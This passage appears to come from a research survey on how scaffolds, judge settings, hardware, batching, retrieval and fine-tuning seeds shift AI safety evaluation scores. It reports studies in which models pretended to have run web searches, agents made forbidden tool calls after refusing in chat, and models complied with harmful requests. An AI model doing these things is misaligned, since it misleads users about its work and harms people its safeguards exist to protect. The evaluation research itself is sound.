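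A WMDP score is therefore useful for measuring what a model knows, but it doesn't measure whether the model would tell a user. The instruction to reply with a letter accounted for most of the effect in these tests. The scoring also differed between formats. Epifantsev and colleagues looked at a single token in the multiple-choice version and searched up to 256 tokens for refusal phrases in the open one. In the multiple-choice version, a model that would have written "B" and then an apology counts as having answered.

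### Opposite effects on different models

The average loss of 7.3 points under map-reduce describes most of the models poorly. The table shows changes from direct access, in percentage points. Gemini's figures exclude sycophancy.

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
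| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

Two models lost about 15 points, two lost 6 or 7, and two gained slightly. Among the five models with complete data, Llama 4 ranked last with direct access and second under map-reduce, mostly because other models' scores fell.

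Under map-reduce, the average sycophancy score barely moved, but Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same items. A developer who read only the average would wrongly conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy in either model.

Gringras looked for a reason in the sub-questions that models write when they split a sycophancy item. Models sometimes copy the user's politics or stated opinion into these sub-questions. Opus did this on about half of the items and Llama 4 on about a quarter. When Opus did it, 18.7% of its final answers resisted the user's view, compared with 46.0% when it didn't. This fits the idea that the copied opinion steers the workers, but Gringras looked for the pattern after seeing the results. The items where a model copies the opinion may also just be harder.

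Some of Opus's loss also comes from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Under map-reduce, the program couldn't find a valid letter in 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers and counted those as unsafe. Excluding them reduces the loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

The wording of a scaffold's instructions can matter more than its structure. Another experiment ran every model through the same chain of four calls but varied how strongly the instructions pushed it to review its answer. Neutral instructions moved the bias score by less than 4 points for every model. Insistent instructions to look for bias lowered the score for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, largely because models began answering "unknown" even when the passage contained the answer. Similarly insistent instructions to look for misconceptions raised truthfulness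 for all six, by up to 18.7 points. Two products with the same scaffold structure could therefore score quite differently if their instructions differ.

### How much a single safety number can carry

Gringras also divided up the variation in all 60,112 labels. Knowing which benchmark an item came from explains 15.1% of it, while knowing the scaffold explains 0.5%. This sounds as if scaffolds hardly matter, but the figure is small partly because of how it works. Each label is either 0 or 1, so most of the variation is between individual answers. A rough calculation from the four average scores gives

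$$\frac{\text{variance of the four averages}}{\text{variance of all the labels}} \approx \frac{0.00086}{0.194} \approx 0.4\%.$$

In the same data, the scaffold accounts for only about half a percent of the variation, yet map-reduce adds one failure in every 14 questions. The benchmark accounts for a large share partly because the tests differ so much in difficulty. With direct access, models pass about 91% of the bias items and 34% of the sycophancy items.

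A better question for anyone who wants a single safety score is whether it would rank models the same way on other benchmarks and scaffolds. The *generalizability coefficient* G measures this. In simplified form,

$$G = \frac{\text{variance between models}}{\text{variance between models} + \text{variance from models changing places}},$$

where the last term covers differences between models that appear on some benchmarks or scaffolds and not on others. The more of these a composite averages over, the smaller that term becomes. G is 1 if the composite reflects only lasting differences between models, and 0 if it reflects none.

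Gringras's estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Only five models had complete data, so it is unsurprising that the interval ranges from useless to very good. Dropping the sycophancy items raises the estimate to 0.58, and including Gemini with a different method gives 0.37. He projects that using 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise the estimate to only about 0.51.

Before the revision, the estimate was exactly 0, and *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* called separate reporting "a mathematical necessity". The newer figures don't support a claim that strong. They leave it uncertain whether a composite score is reliable, which is still a good reason not to use one to approve or block a release. Gringras proposes a table of separate scores instead.

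### Agents with real tools

Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test pipeline and was also one of the six models tested. Without its results, the loss under map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small losses under the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. Excluding Opus's scores doesn't remove any influence it had on the prompts or the rules for reading answers, so Gringras calls for a replication with a pipeline built using another model. An earlier Claude model had also written the sycophancy items.

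Pipeline errors can distort results. In a side experiment on commercial frameworks, a parsing bug counted the pronoun "I" as an answer letter, which widened the gap between two frameworks from 15 points to 48. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw answers.

For most agent developers, the more important limit is that in about three-quarters of the ReAct runs, the model never called a tool and answered in a single call with a longer prompt. Also, only 125 of the 2,617 items (under 5%) were requests that a model should refuse. The result is therefore good evidence that a thinking-and-acting loop doesn't by itself affect answers about bias or truth, but weak evidence about refusals by an agent that can send money or search the web.

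Other experiments suggest that access to tools, rather than agent-style wording, lowers refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that describing the task in the style of an agent did not reduce refusals of harmful requests in two small models, which stayed at 96% and 99%. Refusals fell when the models received tools, and fell further when the prompt included an instruction to use them. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tested models that read images as well as text, tool use increased failures to refuse in every model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, and its rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1% with them.

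A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act on it when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, once as plain chat and once with tools such as one for wire transfers. Fixed rules flagged forbidden calls, such as a transfer without the required approval. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to a forbidden call when it had tools. The lowest figure was for Command R 7B, which seldom used its tools, but every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. The requests in the versions with tools also mentioned the tools by name, and this difference in wording may explain part of the gap.

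Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, compared five existing research agents for chemistry and biology with their underlying models run alone. They sent 50 plainly harmful chemistry requests, collected three answers to each, and counted a request as a failure if any answer was harmful.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
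| None (bare model) | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

A difference of 2 or 4 points means little because it is only one or two of the 50 requests, but the jump from 2% to 72% is 35 requests. All five systems are real research agents, so having tools can't fully explain the jump, and Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the agents cause it. The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, held steady in every agent, but it explicitly refused only 9% of the time inside DrugAgent, so most of its other answers there must have failed to help for some other reason.

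An agent's ability doesn't predict its safety either. On a set of hard science questions, STELLA raised GPT-5.2's score from 62% to 76% and ChemToolAgent raised it to 68%, while DrugAgent cut it to 28%. STELLA didn't change the rate of harmful answers, but the other two agents raised it. A developer can't predict a new agent's effect on that rate from the bare model's score or from how well the agent works, and has to test the agent itself with the harmful requests.

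## Serving and grading settings that evaluators did not choose

Developers choose a scaffold deliberately, but other settings depend on a provider's defaults, how busy a server is, or which hardware was available. Evaluators often don't record these settings. Some hardly change measured safety, while others can move a score by several percentage points.

### The judge's temperature

Japan's AI Safety Institute released aisev, a tool for running safety evaluations in which a language model judges the answers, as open-source software in September 2025 (Japan AISI, 2026). Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that the tool calls its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applies its default temperature of 1.0. Some borderline items passed in some runs and failed in others, with disagreement in up to about half of 20 identical runs.

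A grader's flips, like a model's own, mostly cancel out in an average, but they matter more when a decision depends on a few items. Suppose a company releases a model only if it passes all ten items about weapons. If the grader always passes eight of the answers but independently passes each of the other two half the time, the same ten answers would all pass a quarter of the time.

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 reduced the flips but didn't end them. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers under several sampling settings. Even when the judge could pick only its single most probable token, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs. (The seven were borderline cases, so this isn't an estimate for ordinary items.)

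Other tests of judges at temperature 0 gave very different results:

- In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge of flattery scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of its scores for one answer averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores still ranked the answers equally well at all three.
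- *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) asked judges which of two answers was safer. Some judges changed their votes between identical runs at temperature 0, mostly when they rated the two answers almost equally. The paper advises repeating and averaging the runs of such judges.
- *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) had the model Kimi K3 judge whether replies from a Tamil-language model were usable. Four runs on the same 100 replies passed 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them.

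The 11-point range in the Tamil test is large, but a "usable" reply had to meet several conditions, including correctness, completeness and the right script. The judge also saw each reply among other models' replies in shuffled order, so a new order may explain part of the variation. In the same project, the judge had a limit of 8,000 tokens per call. In two runs, it reached that limit while still reasoning about 21 long conversations and gave no verdict on them. The researchers graded those conversations again with a limit of 24,000.

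Evaluators can't set the temperature of a recent Claude model used as a judge, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* notes that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on older models. Reasoning defaults also change between versions. Claude Opus 4.8 reasons before answering only if the request enables it, while Opus 5 does so by default. The default reasoning level fell from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. An evaluator who changes only the model's name in a script may therefore also change the judge's reasoning settings.

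Defaults can also leave the tested models at different temperatures. In the coding-agent safety tests of *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), several models ran at temperature 0, while Opus 4.8 ran at its default of 1. Four command-line scaffolds set no temperature. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which studies AI judges, lists the temperature in one of its two setups as "Set by the harness, not recorded".

### Why a greedy answer depends on the hardware

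A judge at temperature 0 can change its verdict because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

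- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

A model's logits come from very long sums. How the software splits these sums among processors depends on the type of graphics processor (GPU), the number of GPUs and the number of requests it handles together. The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example, the token "know" was more likely than "have" on one setup (49.75% to 43.91%), while "have" was more likely on another (46.65% to 46.64%). Once two answers differ by a token, the model continues each from different text, so the rest of the answers can differ greatly.

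Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points. FP32 is a 32-bit format with much finer rounding.

| Model | 30 problems, BF16 | 30 problems, FP32 | 500 problems, BF16 | 500 problems, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
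| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |

The 9.15 points amount to fewer than three problems, since each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On the test with 500 problems, over 90% of the first model's answers differed somewhere between setups in BF16, but its accuracy varied by only about a point. Averaging over repeated samples also reduces the variation. With 64 sampled answers to each of the 30 problems, the standard deviation between setups was below 0.9 points for every model.

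These tests covered maths and code, not safety. The two models that reason at length before answering varied most on the 30 problems, probably because small differences have more chances to change a long answer. A short refusal should be more stable, although a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it refuses.

Running a test in FP32 makes it much easier to repeat, but roughly doubles the memory and time it needs. Yuan and colleagues built a version that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is almost as consistent. But if the product runs in BF16, testing in FP32 adds another mismatch between the test and the product. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a correction that makes greedy answers in different formats more similar but doesn't guarantee that they are identical.

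### Other people's requests

Servers process requests in groups, called *batches*, because this is more efficient. On a commercial service, batch size depends on how many people are using the model at that moment. In an analysis that Willison quotes on his blog, the company Thinking Machines Lab names this changing load as the main reason that identical requests get different answers. It argues against the common explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

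*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching also changes refusals. In the first experiment, three small models received the same prompts under different batch conditions, always with greedy decoding. Safety labels from an automatic scorer changed in 0.51% of cases, and capability labels, such as right or wrong exam answers, changed in 0.14%. This suggested that batching affects safety in particular.

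Most of that difference came from scorer mistakes, for instance when a model refused in different words. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. The corrected rate for safety labels was about 0.16%, but this figure is also approximate because only one person did the review.

A larger experiment with 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than capability labels. The rate of safety changes ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. These figures come from automatic scoring and were not similarly corrected. If the same share of the changes were scoring mistakes, the worst model's rate would be about 0.6%. About twice as many changes went from compliance to refusal (159) as from refusal to compliance (81).

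Models whose text changed more under batching also tended to have more changes in safety labels, with a correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is inevitable, since a label shouldn't change unless the text does. The correlation is still useful because a developer can compare texts cheaply before paying anyone to judge them.

Kadadekar also tested whether the content of other requests in a batch affects refusals, and found no overall effect. But the experiment could only have detected a change of 4.7 percentage points or more, nearly 30 times the corrected rate from the first experiment. Of the 31 changes, 28 were towards unsafe answers. That pattern deserves a larger test, especially because Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

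The best evidence that rounding causes these flips comes from a rerun of 55 cases in which the label had changed before. With the standard version of the serving program vLLM, 22 of the labels changed again. With a setting that keeps the calculation the same for every batch size, no label or text changed. The result is convincing for those cases, but the test covered only one program, one type of GPU, and models with up to about 3 billion parameters.

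### Exact tests of an approximate search index

A product that retrieves documents has another hidden setting in its search index. Many search systems turn each document and query into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and look for the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. An exact search compares the query with every document, which is too slow with billions of documents. Products therefore use *approximate search*, which checks only the most promising groups of documents and often compresses the numbers by rounding them. Approximate search misses some of the documents that an exact search would find.

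Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid GPU-CPU Retrieval for Personalized Search at Ultra-Large Scale*, describe what happened when Meta deployed a new embedding model for search. The model had improved relevance in offline tests, but people viewed less after its release. An investigation found three differences between the tests and the product:

- The tests used exact search, while the product used a compressed approximate index.
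- Documents in the tests had richer text than the versions available in the product.
- A later filter still had settings calibrated for the old model's scores.

Fu and colleagues don't report how much viewing fell or how much each difference contributed, so approximate search may have played only a small part. Changing an approximate index also doesn't always do harm. In a 15-day test of a later system, a new way of grouping documents cut processor use by 63.5% with no detected loss in a measure of engagement.

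None of this measured safety, but the same mismatch could affect a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. Suppose an approximate index finds 95% of the documents that an exact search would return. If the product puts five documents in each prompt, about one prompt in four would have a document replaced. Whether that matters depends on which document is missing and what replaces it. The missing document could be a warning about a drug interaction or a set of dangerous instructions.

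### Chance in fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on new data. It changes the weights, so strictly it isn't part of the configuration, but developers also leave some of its settings to chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless question-and-answer datasets. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests.

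In the most extreme case, one version of Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. The models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so some of this gap comes from sampling rather than training.

The main finding held despite this variation, because fine-tuning on these collections made both open models substantially less safe with every seed. Smaller differences are less reliable. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped, so a researcher who trained only one version could have found the opposite. The same problem could affect a comparison of two methods for keeping fine-tuned models safe.

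In a follow-up, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned some models on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Some of these models then gave similarly short answers to harmful requests, often a single meaningless character. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled many of those answers unsafe. An evaluator who read only the scores would have concluded that training on school science questions had made the model dangerous.

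### How large the effects are

The table lists the measured effects from largest to smallest. The measures differ, so the order is only approximate.

| What varied | What the researchers measured | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of a judge at temperature 0 | Range in the share of 100 replies judged usable | 11 points |
| Fine-tuning seed | Largest range in compliance with unsafe requests | 9 points |
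| Hardware and batch size, 30 maths problems | Standard deviation of accuracy in BF16 | 1.7 to 9.2 points |
| Hardware and batch size, 500 maths problems | Standard deviation of accuracy in BF16 | 0.8 to 1.6 points |
| Batch size, 15 models, automatic scoring | Safety labels that changed | 0% to 2.4% |
| Batch size, three models, after human review | Safety labels that changed | 0.16% |

The largest figures come from small tests or extreme cases, and the judge in the first row graded usability. The fine-tuning seed had by far the largest effect among the direct measurements of safety. The Meta case is not in the table because nobody published its size.

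Batching is a minor concern for most safety scores. On 1,000 harmful prompts, a rate of 0.16% would change one or two labels and move the average by at most 0.16 points. If the unsafe-response rate is 5%, the choice of prompts alone creates an uncertainty of about 1.4 points either way. Settings that developers choose can matter far more. Adding five retrieved documents raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers by about nine points. In Larsen's test, changing only the seed at temperature 1 flipped 23.6% of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. Kadadekar recommends checking quantisation before batching, because related studies on the same software found that quantisation had much larger effects.

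Small numerical differences matter more when someone needs to reproduce a particular answer. An investigator looking into a harmful reply may have the prompt and the model, and set the temperature to 0, but still be unable to reproduce the text without the original hardware, number format and batch size.

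## Which configurations a safety evaluation should cover

An evaluator with a limited budget should start with the settings that affect safety most, but testing each additional value takes far more resources for some settings than for others.

| Setting | What it takes to test another value |
|---|---|
| Rank cutoff, decision threshold | Rescoring stored results, plus labels for any items nobody has judged |
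| Number of answers | A calculation for fewer answers than the evaluator drew; new draws or a forecast for more |
| Judge's model, instructions or temperature | Grading the stored answers again |
| Temperature, retrieval depth, scaffold, question format | New answers and new grades at every value |
| Hardware, number format, batch size | New answers, often on machines the evaluator doesn't control |

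Evaluators can publish results at every cutoff and threshold with little extra work, so the difficult choices are about settings that change the answers. Three temperatures, three retrieval depths, two scaffolds and two system prompts make 36 configurations, and running 1,000 prompts at each produces 36,000 answers to grade. Most evaluators will run only a few of the 36, and which ones they should run depends on how the result will be used.

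### One product, three failure rates

People use safety scores to compare models, to describe the harm that users meet and to put a limit on the risk. Each purpose needs a different number. With r(c) again standing for the unsafe-response rate at configuration c, the numbers are

$$r(c_0), \qquad \sum_j w_j\, r(c_j), \qquad \max_{c \in C}\, r(c).$$

Here c<sub>0</sub> is a configuration that everyone agrees to test, w<sub>j</sub> is the share of use that configuration c<sub>j</sub> gets, and C is the set of all configurations a user can reach.

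Take an imaginary product that people use in three ways:

| Configuration | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat at default settings | 90% | 0.5% | 450 |
| Chat with document search | 9% | 2% | 180 |
| Bare API | 1% | 20% | 200 |

The failure rate is 0.5% in the default configuration, 0.83% across all use and 20% on the bare API, the worst configuration. The bare API accounts for 1% of answers but 200 of the 830 failures, about a quarter.

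The choice of number also affects what the developer would fix first. Halving the default failure rate would prevent 225 failures per 100,000 answers but leave the worst rate at 20%. Cutting the bare API's rate from 20% to 2% would prevent only 180, but it would lower the worst rate by 90%. A rival model with rates of 0.6%, 2% and 3% in the same three configurations would look slightly less safe at the default. It would be slightly safer on average in actual use, with a failure rate of 0.75%, and far safer in its worst configuration.

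### Common settings for comparing models

If two models answer the same prompts at the same settings, and the same judge grades them, any difference between their scores comes from the models or from chance. Chance also matters less than it would if each model got different prompts, because a hard prompt tends to be hard for both. A developer who repeats the test on every release can notice when safety gets worse. If everyone agrees on the settings in advance, a company can't search for the configuration that gives its own model the best score.

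*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists comparability as one of three design principles. The network wants identical grading in every comparison but is more flexible about how the models produce their answers, because a prompt that suits one model can work badly with another, and then the score mostly reflects the prompt. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, drew the principles from a draft guide that NIST, the US standards agency, released for comment in January, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes.

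(The network's guidance is mainly for tests of ability. It leaves out refusal tests and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, so using its principles for safety scores means extending them.)

A ranking of models tested at the same settings holds at other settings only if changing the settings shifts all the models' scores by similar amounts. Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 changed places between the bare API and the chat site, so this condition can fail even for two recent models from one company. A better test runs every model in the same several configurations, each close to one that many people use. If one model is safer in all of them, the ranking is probably sound. If the lead changes, the evaluator should report the change instead of averaging the scores.

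### Weighting settings by use

Multiplying the weighted rate by the number of answers a product gives yields the number of unsafe answers that people receive, which can't be calculated from either of the other two numbers. Weighting by use also fits the network's principle of external validity, that test conditions should resemble the conditions of use as far as is practical.

Search evaluators have weighted results this way for years. For example, *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes rank-biased precision as a user's expected benefit, with each rank weighted by the chance that the user reaches it.

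The hard part is estimating the weights, and a small error in them can change the result a lot. If the bare API, the riskiest setting, had a 3% share in the example instead of 1%, with the extra users coming from the default, the rate in use would be 1.22% instead of 0.83%, an increase of almost half.

A developer can sample real traffic uniformly instead of estimating how much weight to give each kind of conversation, because the sample will contain each kind about as often as it occurs. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 deployments. Their forecasts of how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

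The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment again in the test environment. Although the test was built from users' own conversations, differences between its environment and the product explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect their sampling software, which was different from the software that served real users.

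The forecasts were also not clearly better than assuming no change. For GPT-5.4, they beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. They did better where the change was large enough to matter, beating it in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

OpenAI's sample left out API and enterprise customers, though API customers most often choose their own settings. Outside evaluators usually have no access to private traffic, but they can use public conversations. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

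The weighted sum also treats all users and all failures alike. People who call the bare API probably send different prompts from people who use the chat site, so an evaluator should measure each r(c<sub>j</sub>) on prompts from that configuration's users. Failures also differ in severity. Princeton University's comment to the US standards agency contrasts an answer in the wrong format with a deleted production database. An evaluator could multiply each failure by a severity score, but people will disagree about the scores, so it is simpler to publish a separate rate for severe failures.

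### The worst setting a user can reach

A weighted average understates risk when users choose their settings to get harmful answers. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon will use whichever of the three configurations complies most often, rather than spread their attempts across them in proportions of 90, 9 and 1. If that configuration is the bare API, the relevant rate is 20%.

Search evaluation has a counterpart to this. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra, 2023) interprets recall as how well a ranking serves its worst-off user, who needs every relevant document and so has to read down to the last one. Most users stop long before that, so an average over users would be nearly the same whether the last relevant document was at rank 200 or rank 2,000.

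A configuration that nobody deploys can be the right one to test. *Elicitation* means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out the most a model can do. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research suggests that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. A test at default settings could therefore badly underestimate what a skilled user could achieve.

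Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and tested it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). This version stood in for what a determined user might make from the released weights, and the test results contributed to the decision to release them. If the most dangerous version that a capable team can build is below the level of concern, weaker versions are too.

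The search may have missed a worse configuration, so the evaluator has to argue that the search was at least as thorough as a real attacker's would be.

However, when an evaluator tests many configurations, the highest measured failure rate tends to be too high by chance. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true failure rate of 2%, and an evaluator tests each with 200 answers. The highest of the 20 measured rates will typically be about 4%. Retesting the configuration that appeared worst on new prompts removes this bias.

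The network's advice on elicitation guards against the same problem. It recommends dividing the test items into three sets that don't overlap:

- a handful of items for trying things out;
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically the other 20% to 30%, for the final result only.

Evaluators should record every setting they tried, including the ones they discarded, and whether the safeguards were on. Otherwise a reader can't judge how hard they searched.

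The set C depends on the person. The AI Security Institute distinguishes malicious actors by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A teenager with a chat app can reach a few settings, while a well-funded group can build a system of cooperating agents. An evaluator could report a maximum for each type of actor. A single maximum over everything anyone could try is less useful because it may be close to 100% for many models, as it was for Llama 3.2 1B over 10,000 draws.

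### Who controls the settings, and who wants the failure

A company that hosts its own model can make C smaller. If the imaginary product's maker withdrew the bare API and its customers moved to the default, the worst rate would fall from 20% to 2% and the rate in use from 0.83% to about 0.64%, although the model itself would be no safer.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how the model is run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can trivially disable any filters that come with the weights. The developer also can't take the model back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers of open models should set the triggers in their pre-release tests more conservatively. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI,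 a Chinese developer of open models.

The formulas support this conclusion. The developer of an open model can't shrink C and has no usage logs for estimating the weights w<sub>j</sub>, so any weighted rate would be largely guesswork. The developer can at least search for the worst case before release, as OpenAI did. But some users may be unable to produce that worst case. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise that the misuse risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups.

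Users' ability to change settings matters less when they aren't trying to cause the failure. Wrong drug doses, flattery and needless refusals mostly affect people who didn't want them, so the failure rate weighted by how often each setting is used describes the harm well. For weapons instructions, which some users deliberately seek, the rate at the worst setting they can reach is a better guide. One product may need both rates, for different kinds of prompt. Open models complicate this division because a user who fine-tunes one on harmless data can accidentally make it unsafe.

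The choice of settings also depends on what the result is for. A ranking can use unrealistic settings as long as they keep the models in the right order. Deciding whether to release a model involves comparing a rate with a limit, so the rate itself has to be right. If the limit in the example were 1%, the product would pass on its default rate and its rate in use, but fail on its worst-case rate. The network recommends averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. According to Princeton's comment, the US draft likewise says that assessments of serious risks may focus on the best or worst case.

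The limit also depends on what happens after a failure. In Princeton's example, an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it acts alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly tells developers to choose the metric whose failures most resemble those in the deployment.

A developer of a hosted product will often want all three numbers, and getting them takes less work than running three separate evaluations. The default configuration can serve as the common setting and also carries the most weight in the average, so its results count toward both numbers. The extra work comes from testing the less common configurations.

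### Choosing from a grid that is too large

The main objection to testing more configurations is cost, and controlling cost is the network's third principle. Ten settings with two values each make 1,024 combinations. The network acknowledges that nobody has settled what an evaluator with a small budget should test first. A reasonable procedure has five steps.

1. **List the settings that users can reach.** For each one, write down the deployed value, the other possible values and who can change it. A temperature that the provider has fixed drops off the list for a hosted model, while a retry button stays on.
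2. **Vary one setting at a time from the default.** Ten settings with two values need 11 configurations this way. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this the right starting point when there are many parameters and little time. A setting whose effect stays within an equivalence margin chosen in advance can have a lower priority in later tests.
3. **Test the combinations that have a reason to interact.** Temperature and retries are one example, and retrieval and a filter that reads the documents are another.
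4. **Spend more draws where labels are unstable.** In a pilot run, draw two answers to each prompt at each setting and count how often the labels disagree. One answer per prompt may be enough with greedy decoding, but higher temperatures usually need more.
5. **Retest when the deployment changes.** In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute listed new tools such as web search, longer context windows and access to fine-tuning among the changes worth testing.

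An evaluator can't safely skip the second step by reusing another model's results. In Gringras's experiments, switching from multiple-choice to open questions changed GPT-5.2's sycophancy score by only 2.9 points, while insistent instructions to look for bias lowered its bias score by 13.0. For Claude Opus 4.6, the corresponding changes were 32.9 and 2.3 points. An evaluator who had studied only GPT-5.2 would have concentrated on the wrong setting for Opus.

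Collecting extra answers is also useful at rare but risky settings. Suppose the evaluator of the imaginary product can collect 10,000 answers, each to a different prompt. Dividing them in proportion to use would give the bare API 100 answers. Giving it about 500 produces the most precise estimate of the rate weighted by use, because the bare API's results vary more from answer to answer. The standard error of the weighted rate falls only slightly, from 0.089 to 0.080 percentage points, but that of the worst rate falls from 4 points to 1.8.

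Retesting can be necessary even if the developer announces no new feature. For the typical kind of misbehaviour in OpenAI's data, the rate varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt and changes in what people asked may each explain part of this.

### Interactions that the tests can miss

Changing one setting at a time can't reveal an *interaction*, where the effect of one setting depends on another. Suppose a model with greedy decoding always gives an unsafe answer to the same 1% of prompts, while at temperature 1 each answer to any prompt has a 1% chance of being unsafe. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer.

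| | One answer | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1% | 1% |
| Temperature 1 | 1% | 9.6% |

An evaluator who starts from one greedy answer and raises only the temperature finds no change. Drawing ten greedy answers makes no difference either. Only the combination is dangerous, and it is also what a user with a retry button gets. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) measures an interaction as the actual result minus the baseline and the separate effects. For two settings a and b, this is

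$$I = r(a,b) - \left[r(c_0) + \Delta_a + \Delta_b\right],$$

where Δ<sub>a</sub> and Δ<sub>b</sub> are the changes from each setting alone. In the example, I = 9.6 − (1 + 0 + 0) = 8.6 percentage points.

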